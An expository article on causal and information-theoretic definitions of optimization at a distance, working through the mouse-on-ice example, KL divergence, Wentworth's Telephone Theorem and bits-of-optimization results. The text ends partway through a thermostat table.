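# Causal and Information-Theoretic Definitions of Optimization at a Distance

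## Causal graphs, interventions and bits: what the definitions are built from

In AI alignment and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are), optimization means steering part of the world into a narrow set of outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Optimization at a distance is the case where the thing steered lies outside the system steering it, often several causal steps away. For example, a firm sets a price today to make a profit at the end of the year. Researchers have offered several formal definitions since 2008, but according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page kept by the research group Dovetail, none has become standard, and people mostly rely on a sense that they know an optimizing system when they see one.

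It is easy to misjudge whether something is optimizing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly. A valve fitted to regulate the same pipe may do no better on an ordinary day, and a log of the flow could look the same for both. But only the valve moves when the pressure changes. If someone widened the pipe, water would run past the rock and the rock would stay where it was. The difference lies in what would happen if something else changed. Stating that difference precisely takes some vocabulary from the theory of causation, and measuring the size of an effect takes a little more from information theory.

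### The mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues also give an example small enough to work through by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. This choice is the decision, D. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position, X, matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slides the opposite way. Cheese lies in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left with probability 0.1. The utility, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

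A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. Here the graph is a chain, D → X → U. The choice affects the cheese only by way of the position, so no arrow runs from D to U. Each variable also has a rule, which gives the probability of its values once the variables pointing into it have theirs. Multiplying along the chain gives the chance of cheese for each choice:

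- after going right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- after going left, 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The second term in each sum is luck: the mouse slips into the square it did not choose and finds the cheese there.

These two figures describe an intervention, in which something outside the system sets a variable. The intervention written do(D = right) replaces the rule that normally produces D with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. Observing a variable can give evidence about both its causes and its effects, but intervening on it can change only what lies downstream. Suppose that a mouse picks its direction by tossing a fair coin. An experimenter who finds the mouse in the right square should conclude that it probably chose right, since P(D = right | X = right) = 0.75. An experimenter who places the mouse in the right square learns nothing about its choice, so P(D = right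 | do(X = right)) stays at 0.5.

### Three mice, and two kinds of change

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system turns what it observes into actions. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is just the probability that it goes right. Suppose there are three mice. The first is hard-wired to go right whatever happens. The second goes right because it has learned from many earlier runs where the cheese tends to be. The third tosses the coin.

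Every probability in the chain is the same for the hard-wired mouse and the learner, so watching them for a year would not tell them apart. Lifting each of them into the left square in the middle of a run would not either, because both would find cheese there one time in ten. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing a rule, for example by moving the cheese so that the probability of finding it on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1 in every run from then on. Going left would then succeed with probability 0.70 and going right with probability 0.30.

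| Mouse | Chance of going right | Chance of cheese | Chance of going right after the cheese moves | Chance of cheese after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Learned | 1 | 0.70 | 0, once it has relearned | 0.70 |
| Coin-tossing | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of change by whether they persist across runs. A change to a value, such as do(X = left), happens in a single run after learning has finished, so the mouse has no chance to respond to it. A change to a mechanism, meaning the rule that produces a variable, holds across all the runs, so a mouse that learns from one run to the next can adjust its policy. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same intuition with a man who turns on a sprinkler to keep his grass green. He would probably leave it off if the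 grass needed no water, because his behaviour depends on its consequences. Kenton and colleagues turn this intuition into a formal test using a mechanised causal graph, which gives each rule its own variable.

A valve responds to a changed value, the pressure, but not to a changed rule. If someone reversed its action, so that the turn that used to close the pipe now opened it, the valve would keep turning the same way and make matters worse. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about an existing thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so they do not count it as an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, since designers who knew about the altered heater would have built it differently. The rock responds to nothing, the valve to pressure and the learner to a change in the rules, and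 the definitions differ in how much of this responsiveness they require.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Two of the mice have a 70% chance of getting cheese, compared with 50% for the coin-tosser. Most of the quantitative definitions express this kind of difference in bits rather than probabilities. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) derives the field's basic quantities by counting how many long messages are likely to occur.

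The entropy of a variable is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the average number of bits per outcome that a long record of X takes up after the best possible compression. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The location of the cheese, at 0.9 and 0.1, has 0.47 bits, and the choice of a mouse that always goes right has none.

KL divergence, which Witten calls relative entropy, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

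KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

P is the actual distribution and Q is an assumed one. If an observer thinks the cheese is equally likely to be in either square, when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.53 bits per run. Witten interprets this number as the rate at which evidence builds up against the wrong assumption. After 20 runs with the cheese on the right in 18 of them, the results are 2 to the power 20 × 0.53, or about 1,600, times as likely under the true probabilities as under the assumed ones. The order of the two distributions matters, and exchanging P and Q gives a divergence of 0.74 bits. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it never increases when an observer can no longer see some of the variables. Later work on optimization at a distance relies on this last property, called monotonicity.

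Mutual information, finally, is how much one learns about one variable by observing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The mutual information I(D;X) equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution of D and X and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For the coin-tossing mouse, knowing the choice reduces the uncertainty about the position from 1 bit to 0.81, so I(D;X) is 0.19 bits. For the hard-wired mouse, I(D;X) is zero because its choice never varies, so an observer learns nothing from it, even though the ice and the arrow from D to X are unchanged. Mutual information between actions and outcomes therefore depends on the policy as well as on the world, and it can be zero for a system that reliably takes the best available action.

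### Two earlier definitions

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization in terms of robustness. An optimizing system tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly nudging an estimate in the direction that reduces an error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. A ball in a valley qualifies only weakly, because it recovers from a push but can't get past a barrier. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system overcome the barrier too. Billiard balls on a table do not qualify, because moving one mid-roll changes where they come to rest.

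The definition correctly excludes the rock. Flint rejects a similar case, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, because the water only stays where it started and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Likewise, nothing returns the rock to its place once the current has dislodged it, while a regulating valve does bring the flow back to its set level.

Flint treats engine and object as one system and deliberately does not say which part is doing the optimizing. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for income, since a person could not earn much without one. Flint replied that the whole economy, including the person, is an optimizing system, and that the question has no answer for the liver in general. This leaves a gap for optimization at a distance, which requires an optimizer in one place and a target in another. Flint suggests looking for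 parts where a tiny change would give the system a new target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this can identify the decision variable, since intervening on almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had started from improbability. The measure needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a distribution, P₀, that describes what would happen without the optimizer. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

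−log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x).

Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, extends the score to actions by averaging it over each action's possible outcomes. With the coin-tossing mouse as the default, getting the cheese scores 1 bit, because the default does as well half the time, and missing it scores 0. Going right therefore averages 0.70 bits and going left 0.30. The hard-wired mouse and the learner get the same score. The coin-tosser scores 0.50 bits even when measured against itself, so only the differences between these scores mean much.

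Yudkowsky anticipated the hard-wired mouse with the example of a coin that always lands heads. Nobody needs to suppose that such a coin wants heads, because "it always comes up heads" is a sufficient description. Supposing a goal becomes worthwhile when an observer can predict the final result better than the steps towards it. *Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, still uses this criterion. It is easier to predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a game of chess than to predict his next move, whereas a ball on a rugged mountain is easier to predict from the local slope than from a supposed aim of reaching the bottom. The drawback, which Flint's definition avoids, is that whether something is worth calling an optimizer depends on who is observing it and what they can calculate.

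The measure has two further weaknesses. First, a preference ordering ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to weight outcomes by utility, but adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with zero probability could then make the score arbitrarily low. Second, the measure depends on the choice of P₀, and one reader argued in the discussion below the review that finding the right default is essentially the entire problem. A coin toss is an obvious default for a mouse with two options, but it is much less clear what the default should be for a company or a language model.

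### What counts as an estimate

Yudkowsky expected that nobody could calculate optimization power exactly for the vast majority of real-world problems, and the 2026 page repeats that people often cannot apply the mathematics directly. Several of the later definitions do have numbers, but these come from very different settings, which fall into four grades.

1. A thought experiment, or a model written down by hand. The probabilities are stipulations and the rest is arithmetic. All the figures for the three mice belong here.
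2. A toy environment, meaning a small simulated world whose variables and rules the experimenter knows completely. The system inside it may be a trained one with a policy nobody chose, but the experimenter can list the states, reset them and change any rule.
3. A trained system in a realistic environment whose full state nobody can list, such as a language model that works on a computer through its files and programs. Here the experimenter has to sample, and has to pick a few variables to represent everything else.
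4. A deployed system, with real users, in surroundings that the experimenter does not control and may be unable to reproduce.

Most of the difficulty arises in moving from toy environments to realistic ones. Computing KL divergence requires a probability for every outcome under both distributions, and the simplest estimate becomes infinite if an outcome that occurs in practice is missing from the sample for Q. To test a system by changing mechanisms, somebody must be able to change the rule, wait for the system to adjust and then measure its new policy. Kenton and colleagues note that measuring a policy with complete precision would take infinitely many runs. They think their method is most likely to be automated where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

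## Wentworth's proposal that optimizers steer variables many causal steps away

Flint's definition leaves open which part of a system is doing the optimizing. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, starts from that question in *Optimization at a Distance* (Wentworth, 2022). He divides a causal graph of the whole world into an agent and its environment. Arrows into the agent are observations, and arrows out of it are actions. Wentworth calls the dividing line a Cartesian boundary and finds three problems with it.

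Far too many causal arrows cross the boundary. A human body touches the world over its entire skin, and an arrow crosses every time a molecule of hair bumps into a molecule of air, but nobody would call these collisions actions. It is also unclear where to draw the boundary, since drivers often identify with the car rather than with their own bodies, and people who lose a limb stop identifying with it. Finally, the scheme doesn't rule out any object as an agent. Anyone can draw a boundary around a rock, call its effects on its surroundings actions, and claim that the rock wants to have exactly those effects.

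Wentworth's remedy is to consider only agents that optimize things far away from themselves. Two parts of a causal graph are far apart when many layers lie between them. If someone is planning a party, the layers could be snapshots of the universe at each moment between the planning and the party. A reinforcement learner, a system that learns from rewards, also qualifies because its present actions affect later rewards through a long and complicated path.

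In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth described the layers as nested Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a boundary that carries every interaction between its inside and its outside, so the two sides are independent once the values on it are known. The blankets can be pictured as nested spheres in space and time. They can be packed tightly or loosely, so the theory has no unit of distance, and they can extend in different directions. Daniel Filan, the host, imagined a house with one antenna beaming *The Simpsons* and another beaming the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that what survives far from the house depends on the direction in which the blankets extend.

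### The Telephone Theorem

Distance matters because most information is lost along the way. Wentworth had made this precise a year earlier in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the later layers, each depending only on the one before. The argument has five steps.

1. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) can never rise as n grows, because a copy of a copy cannot reveal more about the original than the first copy did. This is the data processing inequality.
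2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero.
3. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach a limit, provided it was finite to begin with.
4. Close to that limit, each further layer loses almost nothing. Any information that travels a long way must therefore pass almost perfectly from layer to layer in the later stages.
5. Two successive layers hold exactly the same information about M₀ only if they lead to the same conclusions about it, so that P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁) for all values that can occur together. If fₙ(Mₙ) stands for the first of these distributions and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) for the second, then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

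Wentworth calls the equality in the last step a deterministic constraint. Leon Lang wrote out the proof for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) then gave a formal version for the whole chain, in which the conditional distributions converge in probability.

The mouse on ice shows how quickly information can be lost. Suppose the coin-tossing mouse is the first in a line of mice. The second tries to go to whichever side the first ended up on but slips to the other side a quarter of the time, the third copies the second in the same way, and so on. The first mouse's position carries 0.19 bits about its original choice. The second's carries 0.05 bits, the third's 0.01, and the tenth's less than a millionth of a bit. Suppose the first mouse also writes its choice on a note, which each mouse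 passes to the next. The note carries the full bit however long the line is, because its contents never change.

In a box of gas, a more physical example, collisions soon scramble the positions and speeds of individual molecules, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Physicists use these three quantities to describe a gas over long periods.

The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, so no length is passed on exactly. But the number of strings doubles each round, so each round adds less error to their average than the last. After n rounds, the average differs from the original length by an error with standard deviation σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),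 which never exceeds σ. Information can therefore travel any distance if there are enough copies of it.

Lang, in a comment he labelled uncharitable, found the theorem's mathematics close to tautological, because predicting M₀ requires only the conditional distribution P(M₀|Mₙ), and a chain cannot keep losing information forever. The proof does not limit the size of the summary, and the theorem holds even for a chain that preserves everything. Wentworth had written that the existence of small summaries was "basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner disagreed, and Wentworth accepted that he had claimed too much.

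They also pointed out that the theorem is about infinite distances, whereas useful summaries operate at finite ones. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has wiped it out by the next galaxy. The same is true of most things people and firms try to optimize. A party next month is many layers away but not infinitely many, so some of the information that will eventually disappear is still there.

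### Actions as the information that survives

Wentworth calls the information that lasts through the layers the abstract summary. He redefines actions as the part of it that flows outward and observations as the part that flows inward. Collisions between hair and air then no longer count, except for their contribution to a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. It also hardly matters which layer one picks as the edge of the agent, because the summary passes intact from layer to layer. Drawing the boundary around the driver alone or around the driver and car gives much the same actions by the time their effects reach the destination. Wentworth compares the agent to a phased array, in which many small antennas are controlled together so that their waves add up to one strong beam.

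The redefinition needs slightly more than the theorem provides. The theorem concerns what can still be learned from a distant layer about one fixed starting point. Discarding the details of an agent's present state requires knowing that they don't matter for anything far away. Lang raised this gap in his comment, though he was not sure he had read Wentworth correctly.

The abstract summary also measures communication, which is not the same as steering. The coin-tossing mouse sends 0.12 bits about its choice as far as the cheese, since its chance of eating depends on which way it went, yet it is not steering towards anything. The hard-wired mouse gets more cheese but sends no information, because its choice never varies. In a comment on *Optimization at a Distance*, Lang asked about a similar case, a laser that beams the text of the Bible into empty space, where it may travel perfectly and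 never hit anything. Lang leaned towards calling this optimization, and Wentworth did not reply.

### The dynamic-programming objection

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, had suggested to Wentworth a couple of years earlier that distant optimization might be important. Wentworth's first response was an objection. Suppose an agent wants to maximize a utility u that depends on some distant variable X. One can work backwards through the layers, a method known as dynamic programming, and obtain a utility over the agent's own actions A that recommends exactly the same behaviour:

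u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)].

For the mouse, X is whether it gets the cheese, and the formula gives u′(right) = 0.70 and u′(left) = 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese behaves just like one that simply prefers going right to going left. If every case of distant optimization is also a case of optimizing one's own actions, distance seems to add nothing to the definition.

Wentworth now answers that the equivalence runs in only one direction. Any utility over distant things can be turned into a utility over actions, but many utilities over actions do not correspond to any utility over distant things. Even a rock trivially optimizes something nearby, so unsurprisingly the interesting cases do too. Shimi recalled a similar intuition from their discussion, that there are more ways to optimize nearby than to optimize some specific thing far away.

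The reverse translation, from a preference about actions to one about distant outcomes, can fail. Suppose a mouse values going right at 1 and going left at 0, and has no interest in cheese. Its preference can still be rewritten as one about cheese, by valuing cheese at 1.75 and no cheese at −0.75, because these values average to exactly 1 for going right and 0 for going left. But suppose the mouse also chooses which whisker to twitch, and twitching doesn't affect where it ends up. A preference for twitching the left whisker can't be rewritten as one about cheese, because both twitches leave the chance of cheese unchanged. With only two actions, the translation is impossible only when both lead to the same chances of each distant outcome. With three or more, it can be impossible even when some information about the choice survives. When a translation does exist, partial loss of information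 means that the values placed on distant outcomes must differ by more. In the line of mice, a difference of 1 between the first mouse's two choices requires a difference of 1,024 in the value placed on the tenth mouse's position.

Wentworth acknowledged in the post that he had not shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not. He promised a proof in one of several posts over the following weeks, but he does not seem to have published it. In the next post of the series, he showed that bits of optimization can only be lost over a distance. This result limits how much steering can reach a target, but it does not identify which systems do any steering.

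One can check the bare claim against the three mice. The coin-tosser gets cheese half the time. If it preferred cheese, it would do better by always going right, and if it preferred no cheese, it would do better by always going left, so it is not maximizing any preference about cheese. The hard-wired mouse and the learner both pass this test. So would a mouse hard-wired to go left, which one could describe as optimizing for getting no cheese. In this example, the idea rules out random behaviour but not fixed behaviour.

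### Objections from readers

In the comments, one reader suggested that a rock is not an optimizer because a messy room stays messy with or without a rock in it, whereas adding a person may leave it tidy. Wentworth agreed that this was the intuition behind the proposal. The intuition works for a rock in a corner, but a rock that blocks a pipe can keep a whole street dry, so its effects reach far away.

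A reader, aysja, proposed a harder case, in which a person presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. Drawing the boundary around either the rock or the person alone seems wrong, but calling the pair an optimizer is odd when the person is obviously the one optimizing. Wentworth replied that the post laid groundwork and gave some necessary conditions, but was not meant to settle which boundaries are natural. He said it left out at least one necessary condition, that the optimization be robust to changes in the environment, and he thought this omission explains why a rock doesn't look like an optimizer. Kenton and colleagues centre their definition on a related requirement, that a system adapt when the rules change.

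The same reader doubted that agents always optimize distant things, since bacteria follow chemicals that are right next to them. Wentworth had studied such bacteria, and on AXRP he explained how *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell senses only its immediate surroundings and tracks whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it swims. If the concentration is rising, the cell carries on, and if it is falling, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Wentworth replied in the comments that a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which is many steps away from what it does now. Bacteria then still fit his proposal, but "far away" can refer to the agent itself a little later.

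The phased-array picture also leaves out feedback loops. A phased array only sends its signal outward, whereas an agent acts on its environment, observes the result and acts again, often many times. A reader called tailcalled regarded these loops as one of the harder parts of agency. Wentworth agreed that a model of agents needs them and said that the picture would be fairly easy to extend to a combined transmitter and receiver, but he did not do this in the post.

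Shimi thought Wentworth had assumed away a central difficulty, which is recognizing an incompetent agent rather than telling a rock from a human. An incompetent agent may fail to achieve its goal and so look like no agent at all, unless one already understands its internal workings. Wentworth did not reply to this comment, and the objection applies to any definition based on results. For example, a learner that has not yet learned where the cheese is may go left and do worse than the coin-tosser.

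When asked about an agent that cares only about things close to it, Wentworth said he probably would not care about that agent, because it would stay in its tiny corner of the universe. His restriction to distant targets is therefore partly a choice about which systems are worth studying.

### Attempts to compute an abstract summary

In 2021, before the post on optimization, Wentworth computed abstract summaries for a simulated network of 50,000 variables. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables pointing into it, plus independent Gaussian noise. The connections formed a random mesh on a flat surface, so most pairs of variables were many steps apart, as most things are in physical space.

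Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and calculated how each variable in one varied with each variable in the other. He then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to count the separate combinations of variables that the two neighbourhoods had in common. At most seven stood out from rounding error, and he thought the true number was probably three. Comparing the first neighbourhood with a third one gave at most eight combinations, again probably three. The two strongest were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging a neighbourhood added variables to its edge but did not increase the number of combinations, so the method was not simply listing the edge variables.

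These numbers come from one run, though Wentworth wrote that others were similar, with summaries of two to five variables. He had also tuned the weights. With smaller weights, noise would have erased everything over a distance, and with larger ones a single pattern would have dominated the network. On random graphs without a spatial layout, where no two nodes are very far apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and often changed depending on which distant neighbourhood he chose.

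Despite its 50,000 variables, the network is a toy environment because Wentworth wrote all its rules. It also contains no optimizer. A reader suggested adding variables that would keep a distant one near zero, which would have brought the experiment much closer to optimization at a distance. Wentworth expected the objective to show up in the summaries of such a system, since information about it would be available throughout, but he had not worked out the mathematics.

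Extending the method to more realistic systems proved difficult. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a progress report from September 2021, Wentworth explained that he had hoped to treat complicated systems as approximately linear in small regions. The plan failed because the information that chaos erases depends on how a system behaves over its whole range, so it cannot be determined from small regions. Exact calculation is infeasible for large systems because the problem is #P-complete, and such problems are thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones. Wentworth nevertheless felt he was very close to having a program that could take in a low-level simulation and output its abstractions.

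The program had not appeared by the end of 2022. Wentworth reported that an attempt on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, "basically did not work". He said a related calculation in an image-generating network had gone quite well, but he had not written up either experiment. In March 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner called it a worrying sign that, almost two years after the project began, nobody had run a major empirical test.

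By then Wentworth was looking for better foundations. He meant *The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2023) to replace the Telephone Theorem, which he had relied on for about a year and a half. At the end of 2023 he and David Lorell moved on to natural latents, which basically solved the problem of handling approximation, according to the 2024 update of *The Plan*.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent by two conditions. The parts of a system must be independent given the latent's value, and that value must be deducible from any one part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. When the conditions hold exactly, the latent is the value of a deterministic constraint, as in the Telephone Theorem. The new results also hold under small errors and do not require an infinite chain.

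Wentworth and Lorell work out only one example numerically. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the majority in the first is 0.058 bits on average. Their theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. They discuss the gas, a biased die and a slowly changing random process only informally. None of these examples contains an optimizer, and the 50,000-variable network from 2021 still seems to be the largest system for which anyone has published an abstract summary with numbers.

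## Counting bits of optimization against a world without the optimizer

In 2022 Wentworth also proved a simpler result, which involves an optimizer and needs no abstract summary. He starts with a marble that could be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down, and the marble ends up in one of the 4 slots at the bottom. This halves the number of possibilities twice, so Wentworth counts two bits of optimization.

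In general, he measures optimization as the KL divergence of the actual distribution of outcomes from a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the optimizer were absent or replaced by something else. He proves that this divergence can only fall or stay the same from one causal layer to the next.

### Why bits are lost over a distance

Let M₀ be the optimizer's direct output and M₁, M₂ and so on the later layers. Let P be the actual distribution and Q the reference distribution. Each layer depends only on the one before it, and the rules connecting the layers are the same under P and Q because the two worlds differ only in the optimizer.

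The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence for a pair of variables equals the divergence for one variable plus the average divergence for the other given the first. Either variable can come first, so the rule gives two expressions for the pair's divergence.

1. Starting from the nearer layer, KL(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = KL(Mᵢ) + KL(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ). The last term is zero, because the rule that produces Mᵢ₊₁ from Mᵢ is the same in both worlds.
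2. Starting from the farther layer, KL(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = KL(Mᵢ₊₁) + KL(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁). The last term cannot be negative, because no KL divergence is.
3. Therefore KL(Mᵢ) = KL(Mᵢ₊₁) + KL(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁), and KL(Mᵢ) is at least as large as KL(Mᵢ₊₁).

The coin-tossing mouse is the reference for the mouse that always goes right. At the choice, the mouse that always goes right has a probability of 1 of going right and the reference has 0.5, which gives 1 bit. The corresponding probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5 at the position (0.19 bits), and 0.70 and 0.50 at the cheese (0.12 bits).

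The last term in step 3 accounts for the 0.81 bits lost between the choice and the position. Suppose an observer believes the mouse chooses by tossing a coin, and sees only where the mouse ends up. In three quarters of the runs the mouse is on the right, and the observer assigns a probability of 0.75 to the choice it made. In the other quarter the mouse has slipped to the left, and the observer assigns that choice a probability of 0.25. The average surprise is 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) = 0.81 bits.

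The figures of 0.19 and 0.12 equal the mutual information between the coin-tosser's choice and its position or its cheese, because mutual information is the average of these divergences over the coin-tosser's possible choices, and on this floor both choices give the same value. But the hard-wired mouse, whose mutual information is zero, now gets a positive score.

One reader recognized the theorem as a standard result from Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook, where it appears as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference distribution is uniform at every layer, losing bits is the same as gaining entropy, as when a tidy room gradually becomes untidy. Wentworth replied that he had assumed someone must have shown it before.

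The same reader warned that the layers must follow the causal order. In the mouse example, listing the cheese before the position makes the bits fall from 1 to 0.12 and then rise to 0.19. The theorem doesn't cover this ordering, because the position still depends on the choice even when we know whether the mouse got the cheese. Wentworth thought his nested Markov blankets would solve the problem.

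### Choosing the stand-in

Wentworth lets the user pick the reference. He suggests uniformly random outputs, or for a trained neural network, the outputs of a randomly initialized one. If the system searches by trying options one after another, the reference could be the first options it tries. The theorem holds for all of these, but the numbers can be very different. Here is the mouse that always goes right, measured against four stand-ins:

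| Stand-in mouse | Bits at the choice | Bits at the position | Bits at the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Goes left 90% of the time | 3.3 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Always goes left | infinite | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is infinite when the real mouse does something the stand-in never does. It is finite when measured at the mouse's position, because any mouse can slip into either square. The theorem still holds, but its upper limit is infinite and therefore useless.

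*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) runs into the same problem when measuring how much an AI changes the world. The event that someone switches the AI on is certain in one world and impossible in the other, so the divergence between the two is infinite even if nothing else changes. The paper suggests trying a bounded measure of divergence instead, but leaves open whether that would work.

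In the comments on Wentworth's theorem, one reader applied the theorem to a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, or 36 million bits an hour. The reader concluded that anything a player can reliably bring about in an hour, such as every character falling over dead at once, must already have had a probability of at least 2 to the power −36,000,000. Another reader, tgbrooks, objected in *All of tgbrooks's Comments + Replies* that this treats the absent player as someone pressing keys at random. When a player walks away, the game receives no key presses, and relative to that baseline a single deliberate key press counts as infinitely many bits of optimization.

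Random key presses did not satisfy tgbrooks either, because they make the result obvious without a theorem. If every possible sequence of inputs has probability p without the player, then any outcome the player achieves with one of them already had a probability of about p or more. A third reader, kave, suggested a stand-in that plays on instinct, such as a model that predicts each key press from the last few, but did not know how to construct one in general. Wentworth agreed with kave that the origin of the reference distribution was outside the scope of his work and was much like the question of where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from.

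Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has pointed out a circularity in such baselines. In an example from Yudkowsky, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The obvious baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction, but the passenger expects to reach the airport because he knows the friend's goal. Constructing the random baseline requires forgetting that goal while keeping everything else one knows about the city. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would have to detect the agent first.

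Sometimes a field already has a theory of what happens without the optimizer. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* compares populations under natural selection with populations under neutrality, in which no gene variant has an advantage. It measures the divergence between the two at three levels, which are the mix of genotypes in the population, the genotype of an individual and a noisy physical trait. In one example, a beneficial variant starts as a single copy, and the distributions have roughly settled after 500 generations. Each level depends on the one before, so the chain-rule argument also applies here, and the trait cannot carry more bits than the genotype.

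Even with an agreed reference, the count can seem far too small. Another commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. If the code is 1,000 bits long and the stand-in sends random bits, the sender gets credit for at most 1,000 bits. The superintelligence's work counts as part of the environment, because it would do the same things whenever that code happened to arrive.

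Wentworth accepted this conclusion but replied that those few lines do not let the sender choose what the superintelligence aims at, which would take more bits. For example, choosing one target from a million equally likely ones takes another 20 bits. So the count limits how finely someone can select among possible futures, but it does not measure how different the selected future is from the present.

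### Optimizers that observe first

The mouse sees nothing before it moves. When a system does observe, the bits of optimization in its actions alone no longer limit what it can achieve. In a toy problem of Wentworth's, the outcome is 0 if an action, which is 0 or 1, matches a random bit, and 1 if it doesn't. A system that copies the random bit gets 0 every time, whereas a coin-tosser gets 0 half the time, so the outcome has 1 bit of optimization. But the copied actions are 0 half the time, just like the coin-tosser's, so they have no bits of optimization. To apply the theorem, the first layer has to include the observation and the action together. These match in every run instead of half of them, which accounts for the 1 bit.

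Wentworth conjectured that observing one more bit allows at most one more bit of optimization. For this question he counted bits differently, giving the system a random goal and measuring how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. With help from Yair Halberstadt's attempts in the comments, he found a counterexample in which a channel can carry a million bits but opens only for the right 50-bit password. Observing the password raises the average amount a system gets through from about a billionth of a bit, when it has to guess, to the full million bits.

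One reader thought locks were a special case, since in most of nature a tiny secret formula does not produce massive results. Another answered that it takes very few bits to specify the catalyst for the Haber process, and that knowing it lets people make ammonia for a great deal of fertilizer and explosives. The first reader replied that this is knowledge of the laws of nature rather than of the state of the world, and that the experiments behind it would take far more bits to record.

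### Freezing the optimizer in place

J. Bostock, another writer on LessWrong, wanted a definition that did not require imagining the world without the optimizer. An early version used a room and a thermostat, each with a few possible states. Bostock let the two interact, then compared the system's entropy one step later with and without the correlation between them, keeping the separate probabilities for each the same. A working thermostat and its room had 1.0 bits of entropy with the correlation and 2.1 without it, so the thermostat scored 1.1 bits. A worse design, which could make the room cycle through temperatures, scored zero. But with continuous temperatures the entropy depends on the choice of coordinates, and Bostock replaced it with a measure of sensitivity that uses no probabilities.

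The new measure compares three histories of the same system. The first is what actually happens. In the second, somebody slightly changes an early variable, n, and everything responds as it normally would. In the third, somebody makes the same change but the suspected optimizer, A, repeats what it did in the first history. One then looks at how far a later variable, m, has moved in the second and third histories:

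Op(A; n, m) = −log |(∂m/∂n when A reacts) / (∂m/∂n when A is frozen)|.

The score is positive when A's reaction cancels part of the disturbance, because the ratio is then below 1, and negative when A makes the disturbance worse. Bostock uses natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the score in bits.

Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees halves the room's distance from that temperature at every step. The room starts at 28 degrees, and the disturbance makes it 29:

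| Step | What actually happens | Disturbed, thermostat reacts | Disturbed, thermostat frozen |
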